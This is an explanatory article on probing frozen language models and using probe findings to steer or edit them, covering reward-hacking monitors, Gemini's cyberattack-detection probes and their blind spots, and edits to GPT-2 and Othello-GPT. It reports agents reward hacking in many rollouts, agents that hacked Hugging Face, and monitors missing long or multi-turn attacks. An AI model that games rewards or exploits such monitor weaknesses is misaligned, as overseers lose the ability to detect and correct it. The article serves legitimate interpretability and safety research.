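# Probing a frozen AI model from outside, and whether what the probe finds lets us edit behaviour predictably

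## What it means to probe or edit a model without changing it

Probing is a method for studying a trained neural network from outside. A researcher runs the network on ordinary inputs, records the numbers it computes along the way, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether an answer is true. The original network is frozen, meaning that nobody updates its weights (the numbers set by training) during the study. By the time *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method, it was a prominent way to analyse language models, and researchers were already debating its limits.

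Researchers have since also tried to use probes to guide edits to a model's behaviour. If a probe finds a property in the model's internal numbers, changing those numbers might change the behaviour in the way the finding predicts. This works in some cases and fails in others. Knowing what the numbers are and what "without changing the model" can mean helps explain why.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

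Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the vector at each position then goes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The other layer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the next token.

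Neither layer replaces the vector it works on. Each one computes something from the vector and adds the result back:

x_new = x_old + (what the layer computed from x_old)

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. So a reading at a middle layer can pick up information from any earlier point, and a change there reaches every later layer.

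Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream's whole space, and rotate the matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the vector therefore need not mean anything by itself, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates.

An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. To read or replace it, a programmer attaches a hook, a small function that the software calls whenever the forward pass (one run of an input through the network) reaches a chosen point. The function can save a copy of h and return h unchanged, or it can return a replacement that the rest of the network uses instead. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024) compares the main libraries for doing this.

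Some libraries rewrite each model's code by hand to add hook points. Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp* that this introduces small numerical mismatches with the original. Researchers who use such a library can therefore be studying a slightly different model from the original, even if they freeze the model.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe in its simplest form and compared it to a thermometer. Working with image classifiers, they trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict the image's label from that layer's activations, and blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network. In the image model ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

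That result is possible even though no layer can add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, because the layers make the existing information easier to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but a person could not identify the lion from it in time to escape. A linear probe measures whether information is present in a form that a very simple classifier can use.

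For a yes-or-no property the probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each coordinate of h, and w·h is the sum of each coordinate times its weight. The offset b shifts this sum, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the result into a probability. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* teaches a procedure in which the researcher runs the frozen model once on labelled texts, stores the activations with their labels, and then adjusts w and b until the probe's predictions fit the labels. For a label y of 0 or 1, training usually minimises −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the examples. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The last step is to score the probe on examples it has not seen.

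A good score still doesn't show how much of it comes from h and how much from the probe. Alain and Bengio found that even in a network with random weights, the first layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, an improvement that could not have come from training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check that has become standard. They probed ELMo, a language model that predates the big transformers, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word got which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

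| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes have about the same accuracy, but the second can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3 accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can even reverse a conclusion about layers. ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

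*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are a poor stand-in for real language tasks, because the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, while in a real task a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags yet looked highly selective by other measures, and questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. This doubt seems right, since memorising is easier when the model itself represents word identity very clearly. Researchers also have not agreed on how complex a probe should be, as noted in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), which reports both linear and non-linear probes.

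A better response has been to design controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when a researcher patches them in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average margin was about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B.

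A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. *Excess Separability* (2026) stresses that a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point. The model may still represent the property in another form or at another layer.

### Three senses of "unchanged"

A probe that only reads does not change the model's weights or outputs, because the hook copies h and the forward pass continues with the original. Monitors for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the task, can work this way.

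A run-time intervention leaves the weights alone and changes the computation. The commonest kind replaces h with

h + αv

where v is a steering vector and α is the steering strength. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual recipe: pick a concept, compute a vector for it (often by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it), and add that vector at chosen layers while the model generates. Take the hook away and the next fresh prompt gets the original model. Text generated in the meantime does not revert, of course, and if it stays in the conversation it goes on influencing what follows.

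A weight edit changes the stored numbers themselves. It persists through restarts and copies until somebody reverses it.

It is tempting to rank these by how much harm they can do, with the hook as the gentle option. The algebra gives no support for that. Consider the last step of a layer, which multiplies some internal vector g by a matrix W, adds a bias b (a fixed vector, the same for every input) and writes the result to the residual stream. Now let a hook add αv at every position:

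(Wg + b) + αv = Wg + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is the same layer with a different bias. Saving b + αv as that layer's bias in the model's file and deleting the hook would therefore give the same outputs on every input, up to rounding.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a bias change in this way. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) apply the equivalence in *Inference-Time Intervention*. Their method shifts the outputs of selected attention heads towards truthfulness. A matrix maps each head's output into the residual stream, so the shifts within a layer add up to one constant vector. The researchers wrote these vectors into the bias terms of a Llama 2 model and released the edited model, which needs no hook.

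The equivalence holds only if the vector is the same for every input, the hook acts at every position, and the bias is in the right place. A hook that acts only on the prompt is not equivalent to a bias change. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias inside a block, before a non-linear step, trains differently from a vector added directly to the stream. The equivalence also does not extend exactly to every weight edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) links weight updates in general to activation changes only to first order, and warns that the link may break when the changes are large.

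"Non-invasive" describes only how an edit is made and doesn't limit its effects. The added vector is the same for every input, but each later layer processes it non-linearly together with the rest of the residual stream, so its effect can differ between inputs.

Li and colleagues call their method minimally invasive, and it does require little change to the code. But in one comparison, their hook disturbed unrelated behaviour more than fine-tuning all the model's weights for truthfulness did. The hook raised LLaMA-7B's prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48, while fine-tuning left it at 2.10. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because the researchers mixed in further training on web text to keep the loss down, and their own method gained more on the truthfulness benchmark.

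Xu and colleagues find the same pattern. On two models, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they varied the strength of steering vectors and of two kinds of weight edit, and measured both the pull towards a target concept and the model's ability to produce a sensible answer. The curves had much the same shape whichever method they used. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives a more worrying example. It averages the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model, then adds that average to the base model's activations as it runs, leaving the weights unchanged. It reports that this produces emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that researchers first saw after fine-tuning models on narrow tasks.

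### Why finding a property does not show that the model uses it

Even if a probe passes its controls and the property really is there in h, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only training sentences in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from one of these networks with 82.79% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.93% for a network trained on the same amount of unfiltered data.

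Much of that information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to the low sixties, still above chance. In a final experiment, they scattered the letter c at random through a toy language. Although c was irrelevant to the network's task, a probe could still detect it well above chance. These were small networks, not transformers, but the experiment shows that a network can encode information incidentally.

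*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Its running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

The bottom rung of the causal ladder is association. A probe can show that activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, but this doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal. An earlier layer might detect that the prompt mentions a weapon, and this could separately cause both the pattern in those activations and the refusal.

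The middle rung is intervention. The researcher sets h to a new value, leaves the rest of the computation intact, and finds that the model refuses more often. This shows that the change to h causes more refusals, on average, under the conditions tested. The researcher still doesn't know whether the model ordinarily refuses by this mechanism, or whether the effect will survive a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusals).

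Counterfactual questions are at the top level. They ask about a particular case, such as whether a given change to h would have made the model refuse one specific prompt on which it gave in. A claim that some component was necessary is counterfactual, and an average over many prompts does not settle it.

Reading a property from a model, controlling its behaviour and explaining that behaviour each need separate evidence. A steering vector can control behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it, because the vector may mix several concepts or push the model along a route it never takes by itself. An accurate probe can also make a poor steering vector, because the direction that best separates two sets of activations need not be one the model acts on. Bau Lab's tutorial adds the opposite mismatch, where the probe finds nothing but an intervention at the same layer has a strong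 effect. This suggests that the model uses the property in a form the linear probe cannot detect.

Papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and they attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its results.

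Neel Nanda and colleagues have argued for a pragmatic standard, on which researchers choose good test tasks and judge a method by how well it does on them. By this standard, someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour can use what a probe finds whether or not the model itself ever uses it. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task means little beyond that task unless it rules out other explanations that would pass there and fail elsewhere. The pragmatists seem right that an edit can be useful without a full account of the mechanism. But the reply identifies what an editor most needs to know, which is what will happen on inputs nobody has tried.

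### Five tests of a predictable edit

An edit is predictable if someone can forecast its direction, size and side effects from the readout (whatever the probe reports) before making it. This definition can be divided into five questions that apply to every case that follows.

1. **Does the edit work?** The behaviour should move the intended way, and by more than it would under an arbitrary push. Li and colleagues tried a random direction as a baseline, and it moved their main score only from 30.5 to 31.2.

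2. **Does the size of the effect follow the strength of the edit?** In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the pull towards the target concept rose in a straight line for small strengths, then bent and flattened out. An extrapolation from the straight part would overshoot.

3. **Does it spare other behaviour?** This is specificity. Loss on unrelated text is one measure of it. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from where they were. Both can miss a rare but serious side effect.

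4. **Does it hold on new inputs?** Joshi and colleagues point to model edits that revert when somebody merely rephrases the question. Different topics and longer conversations are harder tests than a rephrasing.

5. **Did anybody forecast the result beforehand?** A researcher who tries twenty strengths and keeps the best has found an edit that works, which is a different achievement from predicting one. Li and colleagues say openly that they had no theory for the right strength and chose it by trial. Their probes told them which attention heads to push. For the direction they mostly used the difference between the average activations on true and on false answers, and the size of the push came from the search.

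## Probes that only read: detecting reward hacking in a working model

The simplest use of a probe is to monitor a model without editing it. The probe scores activations while the model works, and a high score triggers a response outside the model, such as a pause or a human review. The score only has to track the behaviour, whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads.

An agent rewarded for completing tasks sometimes learns to cheat instead, for instance by finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. This is called reward hacking. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a monitor for it. Goodfire first measured how common the problem is in three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found reward hacking in 50–96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task) across three agentic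 benchmarks.

That count is broad, and its typical cases include models reasoning about hidden tests or copying a solution word for word from memory after being told to work it out. Copying from memory breaks the rules but is much milder than attacking the grader, and counting such mild cases makes the 96% figure easier to believe.

### Finding the signal

Goodfire used a difference in means to find a direction v in activation space. They took the average activation on simple synthetic code examples with reward hacking and subtracted the average on synthetic examples without it. The score for a new token is v·h, where h is the token's activation. Synthetic examples are easy to label because whoever writes them knows which ones contain reward hacking, but the direction might capture a quirk of the examples, such as a coding style that happens to be more common in the reward-hacking examples.

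To check, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates the direction most strongly. One passage explains that manufacturers can design processors to do well on speed tests without being fast in ordinary use. Another describes a machine learning system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into street maps by hiding information in the images. Neither passage is code, so the direction evidently responds to something more general than the examples it came from.

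Both passages describe somebody else's cheating. The direction may respond to cheating as a topic as well as to cheating by the agent, so an agent summarising an article about exam fraud could trigger it. The control for this is a set of "hard negatives", texts in which the agent does not cheat but which closely resemble those in which it does. These matter a lot in practice. In Google DeepMind's monitor for cyberattack requests, for example, the main probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and on 6.71% of innocent questions about security.

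Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read an agent's written reasoning. The second claim matters more because it is the main reason to look inside the model. Its significance depends on the probes' false-alarm rate, since any monitor catches more if it flags more.

### From token scores to one verdict

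A probe scores every token, and a transcript can run to millions of tokens, so a monitor needs a rule for combining the scores, known as pooling. The choice of rule largely determined which monitors worked in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough public account of probes in a commercial product. The probes read prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. This behaviour differs from the one Goodfire studied, but a reward-hacking monitor has the same pooling problem.

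All their probes read a single layer from the middle of the model. The usual thinking is that early layers do not yet represent what a text is about, while the last ones mostly predict the next token. The researchers trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The plainest rule is to average the scores of a linear probe:

score = (1/n) Σ w·h_j

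Here n is the number of tokens and h_j is the activation at token j. Suppose 50 tokens in an attack score +10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is +1.75 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens barely affect the average, which is almost exactly −1. The averaged probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones.

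An attention probe learns which tokens to listen to. It first passes each activation through a small MLP to get a vector y_j, and then takes a weighted average:

score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

The learned vector q sets how much weight a token gets, and another learned vector, v (unrelated to Goodfire's direction), sets its score. A probe usually has several such pairs, called heads, and adds up their results. Weighting helps, but enough irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the relevant ones. If each relevant token gets 3,000 times the weight of an irrelevant one, then 50 relevant tokens hold 99.9% of the weight in the short prompt but only about 14% in the long one. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks. It raised no false alarms on long inputs in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they describe this kind of weighting as prone to them.

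Taking each head's highest token score removes the dilution, because extra harmless tokens can't pull a maximum down. They can push it up, however. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a freakishly high score, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^n

which is 0.02% for 200 tokens and 59% for 900,000. The researchers saw this too. Their basic version, called MultiMax, missed almost no long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.76% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads raised them on 82.14%.

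The final design computes an attention-weighted average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. A single unusual token is now less likely to trigger an alarm by itself, and a million harmless tokens no longer dilute the signal from a real attack.

| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
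|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Attention probe, sliding window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

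The attention probe trained on long prompts did better than the sliding window, but its training cost 22 times as much. Storage is the main constraint. If each activation has 8,000 two-byte coordinates, one layer's activations on a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes, and training needs thousands of prompts.

A running monitor avoids this by scoring each activation as it appears and then discarding it. Even attention pooling works this way, because the two sums in its formula can be kept as running totals. Running the monitor on commercial servers is awkward because they process tokens from many users in a single forward pass, so the hook must track which user each activation belongs to.

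### Setting the threshold

Operators compare a pooled score with a threshold to reach a verdict. In principle, the sigmoid at the end of a probe gives a probability, and the probe is well calibrated if about 90% of the inputs it scores at 0.9 are positive. But calibration holds only for data like the training data, with roughly the same share of positives, so operators tend to set the threshold by counting errors on separate validation data.

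Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. These weights are a policy decision about how much annoyance to ordinary users the company will accept to stop one more attacker, and they cannot be derived from the model's internals.

False alarms are weighted so heavily because attacks are rare. The sliding-window probe misses 8.58% of short attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, then among 100,000 prompts the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 700 false alarms, nearly eight for every attack it caught.

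Reward hacking is far more common, at least on the benchmarks where Goodfire measured it. If half of all rollouts involve hacking, more than 99% of the alarms from a monitor with the same error rates would be correct. So a probe that would raise too many false alarms in a consumer chatbot could be excellent for screening training runs. This advantage would shrink if better training made hacking rare.

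The random starting point for training also affects a probe's error, but far less than the pooling method does. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Compared with a typical start, this reduced the weighted error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points. Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced it by 3.9 points.

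### Probe or language model

The obvious alternative to a probe is to have a language model read the text. This needs no training data or access to activations, and the model can explain its verdict, but it is expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a huge message board the agents had left behind. The analysis cost roughly $400,000, which is affordable for one serious incident but far too expensive for routine checks on every training run.

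A probe uses activations that the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Their paper says in places that the probes are also more accurate, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro outperform every probe in the main results. The paper elsewhere calls the probes and language models "comparable", which is fairer because the error bars are wide.

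The two kinds of monitor fail on different inputs. The sliding-window probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks that were not in its training data, while Flash missed 8.74%. The probe did worse than Flash on attacks that unfold over several turns, missing 26.25% against Flash's 13.51%. It also did worse on prompts from automated red teaming, where an AI system writes new attacks, missing 42.46% against Flash's 20.65%. The researchers say their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

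Because the errors differ, a combination can beat either monitor alone. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model:

- score at or below τ₁: let the prompt through
- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the language model
- score at or above τ₂: raise the alarm

A cascade of a probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though again the error bars overlap. OpenAI's interpretability team combined the methods differently in *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* (2025). They asked the model a question about the text and also probed its activations, which worked better than either alone. This takes more compute than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the question.

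This willingness to use whatever works is now official policy at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) also advise starting with simple methods, such as probing, prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only if these fail. Engels, who also worked on the Gemini probes, thinks that someone who needs to classify something should usually use a language model instead of a probe. Monitoring every prompt sent to Gemini seems to be an exception, and DeepMind has put probes into the public product.

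### How far developers rely on them

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that monitoring a model by reading its text may be getting less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor that reads only the transcript can't assess unwritten reasoning.

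Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences rather than with a single score.

In the Gemini results, a probe that missed about one in ten attacks in short prompts missed nearly nine in ten in longer ones, which tests on short prompts alone would not have revealed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A monitor with unknown blind spots can still be valuable as a second layer, where each extra case it catches is a gain and responsibility for the rest lies elsewhere.

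Goodfire suggests using its monitor to pause runs during a hack, and to find broken training environments that encourage cheating so that developers can fix them. Both uses require the signal only to correlate with hacking, not to cause it.

For an edit to work, the direction must help cause cheating as well as detect it. If it is part of the computation that leads an agent to cheat, subtracting it should reduce cheating. But it might be only a by-product, reflecting the kind of thing the model is doing. Subtracting it would then lower the monitor's score without reducing the cheating, which is worse than doing nothing because the cheating would be harder to detect.

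An experiment could separate these two possibilities with little extra work, since a difference in means is already the usual way to build a steering vector. Researchers would run agents on the same tasks with αv subtracted, with a random vector of equal length subtracted, and with no change. A judge without access to the probe's score would then count the hacks.

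## Editing hidden states through a probe: text topics and board positions

Researchers can edit an activation by subtracting a fixed direction from it. A more general method is to hold the trained probe's weights fixed and adjust the activation until the probe gives the wanted answer. The rest of the frozen model then runs on the altered activation.

The adjustment follows the gradient, which is the direction in which a tiny change to h raises the score fastest. For a linear probe p = sigmoid(w·h + b), the gradient of log p is

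∇ log p = (1 − p) w

Every step is therefore along w, and the steps shrink as the probe's output approaches certainty. The result is an ordinary steering vector whose strength depends on the input. With a non-linear probe, the direction also depends on h, so two inputs can be pushed in quite different directions.

If the probe reads the same activation that the researcher edits, this calculation doesn't depend on what the model does next. Following the gradient produces an activation that the probe scores highly, but the model might never produce such an activation by itself. People make adversarial images, which fool a classifier without looking any different to a person, in much the same way. A high probe score after the edit is therefore very weak evidence that the edit worked, and the researcher has to check the model's output to find out.

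### Pushing GPT-2 towards a topic

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used gradient edits to control what a frozen GPT-2 model with 345 million weights writes about. They started from Bayes' rule:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

Here x is a text and a is an attribute, such as being about space. GPT-2 already gives p(x), the probability of the text. A much smaller attribute model gives p(a | x), so nobody needs to train a new language model for each attribute.

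For topics, the attribute model was a list of words, scored by the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives them as the next token. This takes no training, so it is barely a probe. For sentiment, the researchers trained a one-layer classifier on GPT-2's averaged final activations, using labelled film reviews.

They applied the edit to GPT-2's stored record of the text so far. For each earlier token, every attention layer keeps two vectors, a key and a value, and later tokens depend on earlier ones only through this store, H. The program writes each new token in three steps:

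1. GPT-2 runs forward, and the attribute model scores the result.
2. The program traces the gradient g of log p(a | H + ΔH) back through the frozen model to the store, and updates the change ΔH by the rule ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ. The step size is α, and γ sets how strongly the rule scales down long gradients. The program repeats this three to ten times.
3. GPT-2 runs forward again from H + ΔH, and the program draws the next token from the new probabilities.

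Left unchecked, this soon produces text that scores highly and reads badly. Dathathri and colleagues added two restraints. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the edited and unedited next-token probabilities, which enters the gradient with a weight of 0.01. The other mixes the two sets of probabilities before sampling, in proportion to

p_edited^g × p_original^(1−g)

with g between 0.8 and 0.95 (this g is a mixing weight, not the gradient). Suppose the edit gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the original model gives it 0.0001. With g at 0.9, the mixture gives about 0.09 before rescaling, so a word that GPT-2 finds absurd in context loses about half its boosted probability. A word with a probability of 0.2 in both keeps it.

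To separate the effect of editing from that of selection, the researchers also generated several samples, with and without editing, and used the attribute model to pick the best. Human annotators judged the results and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, one sample | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
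| No edit, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Edit, one sample | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Edit, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all of the effect came from the edit. The edit also did more than make the listed words more likely. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the list, "laws". In a direct comparison, the full method put 47.8% of samples on topic, while a rival method that raised the listed words' probabilities directly, without changing the activations, put 35.7% on topic.

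For sentiment, using a good classifier to pick the best of several unedited samples worked slightly better than editing a single sample, and the text was far more fluent. Combining the two methods worked best. GPT-2 writes negative sentences often enough that repeated sampling can find them, whereas it rarely writes about space or religion unprompted.

The automatic scores also did not reflect the main side effect, a loss of fluency. Researchers often use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, as a stand-in for fluency. The sentiment edit barely changed perplexity (42.1 before, 41.8 after), but the human fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79. A sentiment edit can also change the subject, as when a push towards negative sentiment turned the opening "The chicken" into a passage about chickenpox and flu.

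The researchers also used a toxicity classifier to steer the hidden states away from toxic text. With openings designed to provoke racist output, toxic samples fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With ordinary openings, they fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks". That rise could easily be noise, but the first result would not have led anyone to expect it.

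### Flipping one disc in Othello

Nobody can say in advance which words GPT-2 should write after an edit pushes it towards science, so human judges had to assess the results. Board games avoid this problem. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed studying language models on chess because the rules are deterministic and the position is always known. If an edit changes one piece, a short program can list every legal move on the altered board, so the researcher knows before making the edit which moves a model that plays legally should choose from.

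Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built such a test with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as E3, D3, C4, with no board and no rules. Its top choice of move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

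They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than their rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%. A non-linear probe could in principle work out the board from the moves by itself, but on the untrained network these probes did no better than about 25%, so training must have made the board much easier to read.

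In a made-up example, black opens with E3 and white replies D3. White now has D3, D4 and D5, and black has E3, E4 and E5. Black can play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. The edit will turn D4 black. C4 then becomes illegal because it traps nothing, and D2 and D6 become legal because each traps one white disc against D4. The forecast legal moves are therefore C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6.

1. Run the model on the two moves as far as layer 4, where the probe reads D4 as white.
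2. Compute the probe's loss L for the answer "D4 is black", and move the activation x at the last token downhill: x ← x − α ∂L/∂x. Repeat for a set number of steps, after which the probe should read black.
3. Let the model compute one more layer. Attention brings in information from the earlier move, which nobody has edited, so the probe may read white again. Li and colleagues saw this happen in one of their cases, where an edited disc on C4 changed back at the very next layer.
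4. Edit again with that layer's own probe, and carry on to the last layer. In the C4 case, the model stopped undoing the change after further edits.
5. Take the model's six highest-ranked moves and compare them with the forecast. Each illegal move on the list counts as one error, and so does each legal move missing from it.

Across 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Across another 1,000 that legal play cannot reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Because the two lists have the same length, a wrong move on one means a missing move on the other, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore implies that at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right list. The figure is at least 97% for the unreachable positions, although the model had never trained on anything like them.

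Li retells the Othello result as a story in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, published in The Gradient. A crow outside a window hears people call out Othello moves and starts calling legal ones itself. Someone finds birdseed on the sill laid out like the board and rearranges it, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to probing the model, and rearranging them corresponds to editing its hidden states, which is the only step that shows the crow relies on the seeds.

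This edit does about as well as an edit can on two of the earlier tests of predictability, which are whether behaviour changes in the intended direction and whether the edit works on new inputs. The researchers still had to search for the right layer, and found that editing from layer 4 onwards worked best. Starting earlier alters layers where the model's representation of the board is not yet reliable. Starting only at the deepest layers changes that representation but leaves the model too little computation to work out the new legal moves.

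The score also reflects only some side effects, because an accidental change to another square counts as an error only if it alters which moves are legal. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for disturbing the other squares and found no clear benefit. In one comparison, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

### Mine and yours

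Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was non-linear "in an essential way". Nanda found a simpler explanation in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The model predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. The model therefore codes squares as "mine" or "yours", while the earlier probes had been trained to classify them as black or white.

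A little algebra shows why this defeated the linear probes. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t equals their product for all four combinations of signs, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. Nanda suspects that the original probes did this.

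In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared linear probes trained on two ways of labelling the board. Probes for black, white and empty reached about 75% accuracy, while probes for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%, better than any of the non-linear probes. They also simplified the edit by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer, instead of taking repeated gradient steps.

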